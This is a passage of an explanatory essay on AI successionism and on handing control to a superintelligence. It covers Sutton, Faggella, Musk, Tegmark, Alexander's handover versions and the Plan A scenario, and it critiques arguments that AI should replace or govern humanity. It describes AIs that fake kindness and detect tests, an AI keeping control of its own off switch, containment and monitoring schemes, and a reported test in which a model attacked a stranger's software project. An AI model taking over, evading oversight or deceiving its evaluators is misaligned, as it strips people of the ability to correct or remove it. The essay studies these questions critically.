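4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it, and he encourages people to be proud of this. The steps of his argument support the forecast but give no reason for pride, since a terrible outcome can also be predicted correctly.

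The best-known insult in this dispute is "speciesism." Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of it in 2015 for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Musk is the main source for this story. He repeated it in December 2026 and said the quarrel led him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, as Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) reports. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, published a similar account in 2017.

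Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He thinks it must be conscious and must keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience, a process he calls autopoiesis. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now, and he asks why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further.

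In September 2025, Faggella presented this view to an invited audience in New York that included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Vox reports loud applause and concludes that the view is no longer fringe. One self-selected audience can't show how common the view is, and Vox also expects most people to find it repugnant.

### Davis's case for a cosmic purpose

In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena in March 2026, Ginevra Davis argues that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. She thinks people want such a meaning to be cosmic in scale, to connect with their own lives and to be good. Superintelligence would probably affect the universe more than anything else people ever do. It would also connect with their lives, because an AI trained on trillions of fragments of human writing would carry a faint trace of almost everyone who has ever posted online.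 Davis admits that the last requirement is the shakiest, since nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be good.

She imagines aliens who arrive in 10,000 years and find no people, only machines building vast structures around stars. She thinks human life could still have been meaningful, as it was for immigrants who landed at Ellis Island and worked to give their children a better life. But the immigrants didn't have to disappear to make room for their children, and most of them saw their children grow up.

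Davis's idea of purpose is also open to doubt. She says that a finch's beak is for cracking nuts, although nobody designed it, and that people could have a purpose in the same way. But finches have those beaks because earlier finches with such beaks cracked more nuts and left more young. None of our ancestors survived because their descendants would build superintelligence. Having a purpose also isn't enough to make life meaningful, as an example Davis herself cites from the philosopher Robert Nozick shows. If aliens had bred humans for food, being eaten would be our purpose, but few people would find that meaningful.

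She answers the fear of a worthless successor with a wager. If nothing really matters, nobody loses anything when an AI turns the universe into paperclips. If something does matter, it is part of the universe, and silicon minds should be able to find it as well as carbon ones. However, a mind could find out what is good and still not care about it. The wager also leaves out things that matter to somebody without mattering to the universe. A burnt hand matters to the child who burnt it, whatever the universe is like, so a great deal could still be lost even if nothing mattered to the universe.

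### Musk's bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then stops running. In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought it increasingly probable that they were. He repeated the forecast in April 2025 without saying he hoped it was wrong. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

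Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took this to mean humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone on its way to the stars. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) read it more mildly, as a new version of an old warning from someone who still worries about AI safety. Musk doesn't say in the post what happens to people. But meeting a success condition is normally enough for success, and superintelligence could reach the stars even if no one on Earth were still alive.

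Musk's other remarks this year are mixed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the long February interview that Musk would accept a future without humans if the AIs were conscious and intelligent. In July, Musk told The Economist that people would lose meaningful control within about ten years, and put the risk that AI contributes to human extinction at 10–20%. He still thought it better to keep building because he believed nobody could realistically stop the technology, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026). In December, he said he wanted humanity and AI to develop together, as Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports.

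These remarks are easier to reconcile if Musk is making the best of something he thinks he can't prevent. He could be glad that something valuable would survive humanity's replacement without wanting humanity to be replaced.

### The argument step by step

The best case for succession doesn't need a cosmic purpose or a forecast. It runs roughly as follows:

1. How much a life matters doesn't depend on whether the mind runs on neurons or on silicon.
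2. AI minds could have far more of whatever makes a life matter.
3. Preferring humans just because they belong to our own species is a prejudice, like racism.
4. A world of such minds would therefore be better than ours, and nobody could fairly prefer ours.
5. So if humanity is in the way, it should make room.

The first premise is the strongest. If you learned that your oldest friend had always had silicon chips in place of neurons, you would be astonished, but you would still care what happened to him. Nina Panickssery argues against successionism in *Why I am not a successionist*, but she agrees that a definition of value that required biological bodies would be hard to justify. The premise is a moral claim, and it leaves open whether only living tissue can produce feelings. If so, silicon minds would matter less because they felt nothing, and their material would matter only as the cause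 of that.

The second premise could be true in several ways. If a computer could run a thousand happy minds on the energy that one human body needs, total happiness could be vastly greater even if no single mind was happier than a person. AI minds might also be happier, or each might count for more morally. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, notes that most philosophers think nothing counts for more than a human being, and asks whether they are right. Faggella hopes for beings as far above people as people are above rodents. People poison rats for eating their grain, so anyone who shares that hope has to accept the uncomfortable possibility that such beings would treat people the same way.

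Some people expect the successor to be morally better as well. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* argues that evolution built cruelty into human psychology, that education won't remove it, and that the answer is a "Homo sapiens 2.0". But AI learns from the writing of those same flawed humans. In this year's AISI test, a model attacked a stranger's software project, which gives little reason to think it was kinder than people are. Even if a better mind is possible, that is as much a reason to improve people as to replace them.

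### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

The word "speciesism" comes from the campaign for animals. Peter Singer, the philosopher who made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), argued that equal pain deserves equal concern whatever species feels it. By that principle, a conscious AI's pain would count as much as a similar pain in a human, but the human's pain would still count in full. Similarly, people who oppose racism want equal concern for everyone, but they don't think this lets a happier people take a less happy people's land. Page's charge is therefore a good reason to share the world with conscious machines, but not to leave it to them.

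Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He argued that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view, but that humans are important to humans. We can help a drowning man because he is a human being, without first showing that humans are important to the universe.

Williams then imagines wise and fair-minded aliens who come to Earth and conclude, correctly by their own standards, that things here will never improve until they remove us. Some humans might find the aliens' case convincing and help them. Williams thinks the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?"

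Singer replied that people also ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, to make doubters look like traitors. That is a fair reply if Williams's question is meant to end every argument, since a racist can ask it too. It is weaker against someone who only refuses to help destroy their own side. You wouldn't call a small tribe bigoted, for example, for refusing to die out so that more talented neighbours could take its place.

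Panickssery makes the same defence using the example of family. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels similarly about humanity, a preference she calls hardwired. One reader replied that he has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to resist it. His example shows that an instinct isn't a justification. But most people still endorse their love for their families when they think about it calmly, and few endorse their urge to hurt opponents. The same reader also thought people might come to love an artificial successor as they love their grandchildren.

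The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason that doesn't depend on instinct. He thought that people who value something have reason to keep that particular thing, even if they could exchange it for something somewhat better. A museum that burned a Vermeer to make room for a slightly better painting would have misunderstood why it had a collection. A big enough improvement could outweigh Cohen's reason, however. The reason also applies only to what already exists, so it supports protecting present humans and their way of life more than it supports protecting humans a million years from now.

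### Why not keep both?

Even someone who accepts the first four steps can reject the fifth, because better minds could exist alongside people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares three ways to divide the resources of a very rich future. "Digital minds" here are ones that get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources:

| Who gets the resources | Judged by total wellbeing | Judged by ordinary human wishes |
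|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | Very poor | Best |
| Digital minds get everything | Best | Terrible |
| Digital minds get 99.99% and humans 0.01% | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps over 90% as good as the best |

The human share, 0.01% of the Sun's output, is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A successionist who wants to maximise wellbeing would gain almost nothing by insisting on having that share too. One of Panickssery's readers proposed a similar bargain for the universe, in which people with ordinary values would get everything within a billion light years and those with grander ambitions would get the rest. If ships can travel 10 billion light years, people with ordinary values would get a thousandth of the reachable volume.

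Another reader objected that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about to give someone else a small chance at utopia. That risk is the main difficulty with sharing. There is plenty of room, but people would first have to create minds much more powerful than themselves and then rely on them to keep the bargain. If that can't be done safely, the successionist must either give up on superhuman minds or gamble with everyone's lives.

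### Who has the right to decide?

It can be wrong to bring about a better outcome. For example, a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs. Similarly, living people have a claim not to lose their homes, their children's future or their lives, even if the minds that replaced them would be happier. Kulveit points out that most people want their children to inherit the world, so successionists would have to use force or trickery.

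*Alignment and succession* puts this more defiantly, saying that people may keep living and holding power even if somebody proves that something else is "more optimal". A reader asked why AI companies, or the AIs themselves, shouldn't claim the whole universe in the same spirit. The answer has to be that the permission covers keeping what you have, not taking what others have. People would need a better argument to claim every galaxy for humanity in advance.

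These rights belong to people who exist. If everyone freely decided to have no more children, and the last humans died of old age while artificial minds carried on, nobody would have wronged anyone. Anyone who still thinks this would be a loss has to appeal to something other than rights, such as Williams's loyalty or Cohen's attachment to particular things.

Such a decision would also be irreversible. Kulveit argues that people don't yet understand consciousness or value well enough to know what they would be destroying. He thinks humanity could become much wiser, both individually and collectively, and that a wiser humanity should decide whether to hand anything over. Joe Carlsmith similarly told Faggella in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* that he would like the successor to be a wiser civilisation, with AI as tools that help people think more clearly about what is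 good.

Waiting would lose very little by the successionists' own measure. Ord has estimated that cosmic expansion puts about one part in five billion of the universe out of reach each year. A delay of a thousand years would therefore lose about one part in five million, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a worthless successor by more than that. This assumes that somebody could hold back every impatient developer for a thousand years, which Sutton denies in the first step of his argument. But if he is right, the conclusion should be that people need better ways to act together.

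### Would the successor feel anything?

If the successor isn't conscious, the argument fails at its second premise. The universe would resemble the rich society Bostrom describes, which contains nobody whose welfare counts. Many successionists agree that the successor must be conscious. In The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees tells Faggella that humanity is a stepping stone, with the proviso that its successors be conscious. One of Panickssery's readers found that even Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI, would be unhappy with a future without feeling.

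A researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI learns from human text and so the human spirit would live on. By that standard, a town would survive the death of everyone in it as long as its library remained.

Scientists in 2026 have no agreed test for machine consciousness, and asking the machine doesn't help much because AI learns to talk about feelings from people who have them. Companies often train their assistants to deny being conscious, while users grow attached to characters that claim to be, so a model's answer may depend mostly on which of these pressures was stronger.

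Researchers have tried two other approaches, one of which looks at how a system works. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used leading scientific theories of consciousness to list 14 features that would count as evidence for it. One is a "global workspace", through which specialised parts of a mind share information. They found that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with many of the features. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. People who think consciousness requires a living body reject that assumption.

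The other approach tests whether a model's reports about itself are accurate. In 2025, Anthropic researchers identified the pattern of internal activity associated with a particular idea, inserted it into a model while it was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the idea about 20% of the time. This is evidence that models can sometimes report their internal states correctly. It is much weaker evidence of feeling, because a system can report its internal state without feeling anything, as a phone does when it displays its battery level.

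Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. In the 2020 survey that also asked philosophers about uploading, about 3% thought that some AI systems of the time were conscious, while 39% thought some future ones would be. Someone who let a successor replace humanity while only 60% sure it would be conscious would be accepting a 40% chance that human experience would end and nothing like it would follow. Consciousness alone wouldn't be enough, because a conscious successor could suffer.

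### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism appeals to people partly because it relieves a painful tension. Most AI developers know the arguments that their work could end in disaster, but they are speeding up that work anyway. Hardly anyone can bear to see themselves as a villain, so an idea will spread well among these developers if it makes them heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future.

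Kulveit thinks successionism can do all of this by reusing old ideas. If humans are just cruel apes, losing them is less sad; if AIs are our children, giving them the world is generous; and if progress makes succession inevitable, nobody who works on it is to blame. He adds that AI can now spread such ideas, since some chatbot characters tell their users about partnership between humans and machines or about cosmic evolution.

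Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he says his account of why it spreads doesn't bear on whether it is true. People can believe something because it comforts them and still be right. One critic complained that he should have answered the successionists' arguments before explaining their psychology, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit conceded that he could have used several ideologies as examples. His account is still a useful warning to anyone who works on AI and finds the case for succession a great relief.

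### Do transhumanists want the same thing?

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that people who hope to become posthuman are closer to the successionists than they admit. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. Many transhumanists who warn that AI could wipe out humanity worry only about final extinction. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, for instance, a world with posthumans and no humans could count as a great success. Torres also doubts that posthumans would let ordinary humans keep much of the world.

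The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has a similar complaint. He thinks that keeping humanity human is the most neglected goal for the long-term future, and that people who plan for that future often promote technologies that threaten that goal.

Torres is right about the species, but transhumanists can reply that what matters is how it ends. Latin died out as an everyday language as each generation spoke it slightly differently, until people were speaking French, Spanish and Italian, but parents and children could always understand each other. The Aboriginal languages of Tasmania died out because colonisation destroyed the communities that spoke them. A linguist might list both Latin and the Tasmanian languages as extinct, but only the second loss was a catastrophe for the speakers.

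Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement, with each generation endorsing the next and giving birth to it, as happened when our ape ancestors became human. She contrasts this with a scenario in which apes raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet. A bootloader is useful only for what it loads, but Panickssery says she values her children for themselves, whether or not they ever give her grandchildren.

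The reply works only if people change willingly, and some supporters of the change don't promise that. A biologist at Faggella's event hoped that people would merge with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group to make it through. Even without a plan like his, competition could push people into changes they would never have chosen. One of Panickssery's readers asked how far behind the frontier people should be able to stay and still live well, and how much others should subsidise someone who prefers to wait for the second generation of uploading technology. Without any subsidy, a woman who declined every upgrade might be unable, after twenty years, to earn a wage, follow a court case or afford the land under her house. If she then agreed to upload, her consent would mean little, because she would have had no other way to support herself.

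## Is life under a benevolent superintelligence a good outcome?

People who don't want machines to replace humanity may still want a kind superintelligence to take charge and look after everyone. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes twelve "aftermath scenarios" for the world that follows the race to superintelligence. Four of them differ mainly in who rules, whether people can leave, and whether they know what is going on:

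| Scenario | Who rules | Can people leave? | Do they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | The AI, openly | They can move between regions but can't escape its basic laws | Yes, and most approve |
| Protector god | The AI, in secret | No, though few see anything to leave | Many doubt that the AI exists |
| Zookeeper | The AI, openly | No | Yes, and they lament it |
| Enslaved god | The people who control the AI | That depends on those people | They may know about the AI but not what its controllers ask of it |

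In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, a superintelligence ends poverty and disease and divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as art, religious life and pleasure. It makes everyone wear a bracelet so it can watch them and, if necessary, sedate them. It bans building weapons or a rival superintelligence. Tegmark expects some people to resent the limit on how many children they can have and others to miss having real challenges. Bostrom takes up the second problem in *Deep Utopia*.

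The protector god avoids most of this resentment by hiding. It nudges events in a good direction while people still feel that they control their own destiny. But it has to let some preventable suffering happen, because curing every cancer overnight would reveal its existence.

The zookeeper AI has the same power over people as the benevolent dictator and uses it just as openly, but it keeps them alive for its own purposes, as a zoo keeps pandas. The two scenarios differ only in what the AI wants, so only the dictator's continued goodwill would protect people from being kept the same way.

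The enslaved god is the only one of the four scenarios that leaves humans in control, and Tegmark thinks the result could be wonderful or terrible depending on who those humans are. If the AI is conscious, keeping it captive may also wrong the AI.

### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks gave the fullest picture of a pleasant life under superintelligence in his stories about a civilisation called the Culture, published from 1987 to 2012. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its spaceships and artificial worlds. The people have no money and hardly any laws, live for about 400 years, and can change sex or release drugs into their own blood at will. If someone commits murder, a drone follows them to stop them from killing again.

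Everyone in the Culture knows about the Minds, just as people under Tegmark's dictator know who rules them, but people in the Culture can also leave. Before the Culture goes to war with an alien religious empire, its citizens vote, and many who oppose the war leave to form their own society. The Minds could read everybody's thoughts, but they consider this shameful and shun the one ship that does it.

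Even so, Banks's Minds keep secrets from people. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a bored board-game champion, who ends up competing in a cruel empire's tournament. He learns only afterwards that the Minds used him to bring the empire down, and he never finds out that the blackmailer travelled with him in disguise. The Minds' cause is good and he comes home safely. But he knew only that the Minds ran his society, not what they were doing with him, so in this respect he was living under a protector god.

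Banks could simply decide that the Minds were good. His novels help readers judge whether they would like life under them, but they give no evidence that anyone could build good machines like these or recognise them as good.

### Alexander's case for handover

Handover means deliberately giving a trusted superintelligence the power to direct civilisation while people live on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander complains that critics confuse handover with successionism. Successionists would let AI override human interests, while supporters of handover think aligned AIs in power might serve those interests best.

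Alexander argues that the state is a service provider that keeps order, redistributes money and helps people coordinate. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He sets out five versions of handing government over to machines, from the weakest to the strongest.

The weakest is "Kemalist AI". The name refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic and whose army later saw itself as the republic's guardian. Alexander fears that whoever commanded automated workers and soldiers could seize power permanently, because the machines would obey orders that people might refuse. Requiring the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs to approve every order wouldn't solve this, because those officials could take over together. He therefore wants AI soldiers that are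 loyal to democracy itself.

In the second version, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for office. Alexander asks readers to imagine a candidate that can't lie, has no desires of its own, and agrees with them more than any human candidate does. In the third, the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI on their political views. These AIs negotiate and vote on the citizens' behalf, but any citizen can step in and vote directly.

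In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Teslo (2026) quotes the fifth version, which Alexander calls "God". In this version, once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version.

The argument for the weakest version is the most convincing of these, because it doesn't assume that machines will be wiser than people. Somebody or something has to decide which orders an automated army will obey. Anyone who says humans should stay in charge still has to say which humans, and what would stop them from abusing that power.

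### What Plan A would hand over

The AI Futures Project, which predicted disaster in *AI 2027*, published a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. According to the group's announcement, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

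Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work between two governments that don't trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training AI, but under a ceiling on its abilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts.

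During the pause, the AIs work on the alignment problem inside guarded data centres. Their outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search visitors for memory sticks. AIs from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious and report it to people. Researchers also create some misaligned models on purpose, under tight control, to see what they would do. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan delays building one.

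Life would change enormously even during the pause:

| Year in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2033 | Every American starts to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million, after adjustment for collapsing prices |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work |
| 2040 | AIs gain final control over the military, and superintelligence follows |

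AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 in the scenario described in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, from the Japanese technology site ITmedia. The countries agree to let their economies double at most once a year, because an unequal boom could start another arms race. If one economy grew by 150% a year and its rival by 100%, the first would gain a ninefold lead in ten years. According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader of the announcement, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is roughly 70% a year, or a doubling every sixteen months.

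The plan ties the dividend to the supply of computing power, so it rises 64-fold in two years, much faster than the economy is allowed to grow. People could buy far more of whatever machines make cheaply, but the amount of coastline would still limit the number of houses with a sea view.

Around 2040, if researchers are confident that the AIs are fully aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make everyday decisions. But if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. The AIs then develop superintelligence, which helps human governments plan the future, including how to divide up the galaxies.

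According to Semafor's *View*, Plan A reads a bit like a fairy tale because it requires world leaders to set aside politics and greed. One reader of the announcement doubted a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Kokotajlo concedes that adoption is unlikely. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

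Its ending is closer to Alexander's weakest version of handover than to his strongest. But the human leaders would govern only as long as the AIs let them, and a superintelligence advising them could influence policy without giving orders.

### Who opposes handover?

Someone building AI at a large laboratory told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any other option. His greatest fear was that everyone would die. Teslo objects that handing over control would leave people comfortable but no longer deciding the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such rule, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

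Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but speaks for himself, calls the belief that human control must end the "silent consensus". In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published on Hyperdimensional, he compares people in such a future to passengers in a very nice car who have no say in where it goes. He grants that machines may come to understand the world better than people do, but he thinks a citizen shouldn't lose her standing to a more intelligent machine any more than she does to a neighbour with better judgement.

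On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems, and that executives elsewhere were pushing back. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Ceding "some decisions" could mean anything from letting an AI drive a bus to letting it command an army, so the report doesn't show how many employees would support handover in Alexander's sense.

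Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. People have defended autocracy since ancient times by saying that it makes better or faster decisions. Amodei doubts that it does, but he thinks that even if it did, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only with adequate safeguards. Alexandr Wang of Meta, who had also rejected handing over control, thought a future with more human agency was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", as Common Dreams reported.

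Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the laboratories have a plan that would achieve this. He thinks every alternative to handover he has heard, other than not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI, so that humans stay in control and well-behaved systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would also need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

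Mowshowitz hasn't proved that a stable alternative is impossible, since nobody has searched for one for long. But those who promise both superintelligence and human control should explain how the two would last together. Altman and Brockman partly accept this by naming what they would give up if they couldn't have both. A decision not to build superintelligence would also have to last, and it would need inspections much like those in Plan A.

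Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that asking whether "machine gods" will be good or evil discards information people need to deal with AI now, and that AI is better treated as a social and cultural technology. This is a useful warning for anyone writing laws about today's chatbots, whose effects depend heavily on the companies that sell them and the people who use them. But if a machine could run an army and a government, people would still have to decide whether to let it, even if they thought of it as a social and cultural technology.

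### Is good treatment enough?

Control has instrumental value. For example, people who can remove a bad ruler are less likely to starve under one. If a superintelligence were certain to treat everyone well, this reason for wanting control would disappear, and control would be valuable only for its own sake.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time. He concludes that freedom requires protection from anyone's unchecked power, however gently they use it. By this standard, nobody is free under Tegmark's dictator. In the Culture, the freedom to leave helps, but only as long as the Minds allow it.

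Supporters of handover can reply that most people already have almost no control. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that a typical American vote had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Someone who lost that chance but gained two hundred healthy years might think she was much better off.

But her vote matters more than this suggests, because millions of people who each have a tiny amount of influence can together vote out a government, and politicians know it. Handover would take this shared power from all of them at once.

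In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a perfect ruler of "superhuman mental activity" who managed all the affairs of a people, and asked what kind of human beings would develop under such a government. He thought they would become passive, since people who can't affect a decision have little reason to think about it.

Mill's prediction gives a superintelligence that cares about people a reason to hold back. It could leave schools, towns and laws to them, let them make mistakes they can recover from, and step in only to prevent disasters. This would address much of Mill's worry but none of Pettit's, because the AI would still decide when to step in. How much of a loss that is to someone depends on whether they want the experience of running their own affairs or the assurance that no one could stop them.

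### What would count as consent?

Suppose every adult on Earth voted on handing power to a superintelligence, and 80% were in favour. More than a billion people would still come under a ruler they had rejected. Democracies often overrule minorities, but the losers can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election. A permanent handover would deny them that chance, so it needs much broader agreement than an ordinary law does.

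The voters would also need a real choice. If companies build superintelligence first and then ask people to choose between a kind machine and probable death, nearly everyone will choose the machine, which would show only that they prefer it to dying. The laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo was in much this position, though he at least had helped create it. For a fairer choice, people would have to be asked while it was still realistic not to build superintelligence.

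Plan A would leave more time for such a vote but doesn't guarantee one. Alexander says countries other than the United States and China would join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Those countries contain nearly four-fifths of the world's people.

People born after the handover couldn't vote on it, and David Hume argued in 1748 that merely staying under a government doesn't amount to consent. He compared the idea to saying that a man freely accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, although others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. The Culture's citizens have somewhere else to go. On Earth, the AI could set aside land for those who refuse its rule, but it would still have to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, so they would remain under its power even if they avoided its schools and hospitals.

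### Could anyone verify that it was benevolent?

Teslo asks how people could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Years of good behaviour would prove little, as the ending of *AI 2027* illustrates. Kokotajlo cites the risk of hidden failures as a main reason why alignment can't be achieved by fixing faults as they appear.

Better tests would have to catch AI systems that only pretend to be kind. Suppose 100 systems all seem kind, but ten are pretending. If the pretenders can tell when they are being tested, all 100 pass any test of behaviour, and a system that passes still has a one in ten chance of being a fake. Suppose researchers then learn to examine the systems' internal workings and catch nine of the ten fakes without rejecting any genuine system. One of the remaining 91 is still pretending. A second examination, equally good and independent of the first, would reduce the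 risk to about one in 900. But if both examinations relied on the same mistaken theory of how AI represents its goals, the second might not catch the remaining fake.

Plan A has the most to offer here. It proposes that companies publish how they train their AIs and what values they put into them, so outsiders could look for mistakes the developers had missed. Researchers would have years to study systems that weren't yet strong enough to escape. They might also replace today's models with more mathematical designs whose behaviour they could prove things about. Nobody knows whether any of this would work, and a result that held for an AI at human level might fail for a superintelligence.

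A proof would also need a definition of benevolence, and people don't agree on one. A devout family might think an AI had badly harmed their children by making them happy atheists, while the children would thank it. Examining the AI could show that it followed its definition, but people would have to settle on the definition themselves. Plan A sets aside time for this debate. Alexander expects the debate would probably end with countries, companies or individuals giving their AIs different values, and the AIs bargaining over the conflicts.

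### Could people reverse it?

Plan A is designed to be reversible until 2040. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the data centres built under it, so nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before. If alignment remained unsolved, Kokotajlo says, the pause could continue indefinitely. That may be hard, since Alexander expects the agreement to weaken within a few decades. Chips would improve, governments would quarrel, and a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might catch up in a little over ten years.

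After 2040, reversal would depend on the AI. People could build in an off switch, but an AI that controlled the army would also control access to the switch. It would let people use it if it were still aligned, but might not if it had gone wrong, which is when they would need the switch most.

Alexander's order from weakest to strongest is therefore misleading in one respect. An AI president under a human army could be voted out at the next election. AI soldiers under a human president would be much harder to remove, even though they make fewer decisions. In Alexander's account, the AI president takes office after the AI soldiers are in place, so voters could replace the president only if the soldiers accepted the vote as valid.

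Guardians who decide for themselves whether a republic is in danger may overthrow its elected government, as the Turkish army did in 1960. The prime minister, Adnan Menderes, was hanged the next year. Designers could give AI soldiers a narrower power, to refuse orders but never to act without them. Such soldiers couldn't stage a coup like that one, but they could still paralyse a government by refusing all its orders.

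Small yearly risks also add up when a ruler is permanent. If an AI ruler that nobody could replace had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong each year, it would have about a 63% chance of going wrong within a thousand years. Human rule carries risks too. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to about 63% in a century, and Alexander wants AI to prevent this kind of danger. An AI might also keep its values more reliably than a line of human rulers. These replies support handing over the missiles only if the AI is in fact safer, so being able to reverse the decision matters most when people are least sure of their tests.

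### Delegating a task and delegating the choice of ends

Amodei distinguishes an AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug from one that runs the world. A passenger in a driverless taxi gives up steering but still chooses the destination. If the car takes her to the wrong place, she can tell it has failed, get out and walk.

Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection works for jobs where everyone agrees on the result, such as a clean street, and only has to decide who can best produce it. A legislature also has to decide how much growth to give up for leisure, or how much privacy to give up for safety. A more intelligent legislator could predict the results of each choice more accurately, but people who agreed on every prediction could still want different things.

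In practice, it can be hard to delegate a task without also delegating the choice of ends. Suppose a mayor asks an AI to reduce deaths on the roads. It could rebuild the junctions, lower the speed limit or ban private cars. All three would save lives, but the first takes money from other services, the second makes journeys slower, and the third removes a freedom that many people value. If the mayor lets the AI pick one, she has let it decide part of what the city should give up for safer roads. She could keep that choice by asking for all three plans with their drawbacks. But if she had to approve a thousand such choices a day, she would soon be approving whatever the AI recommended, and people could lose their influence this way without ever voting to give it up.

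Telling an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit leaves people no ends to choose. It also gives them nothing to check the result against, because the instruction rules nothing out. The Parliament of Angels leaves people much more to decide. A citizen's AI is supposed to vote as she would if she were better informed, so it might support an airport she opposes if it has read studies that she hasn't. The AI is acting as her adviser if it explains its vote and she can still overrule it, but if she can't follow the explanation and stops asking, it has begun to choose her ends as well as the means.

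## How much value could be lost even if humanity survives?

A superintelligence that chose people's goals for them could ruin the future even if it shared nearly all their values. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that the future will contain almost nothing of value unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. Yudkowsky has compared getting those values almost right to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which connects you to someone else entirely.

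### One missing value

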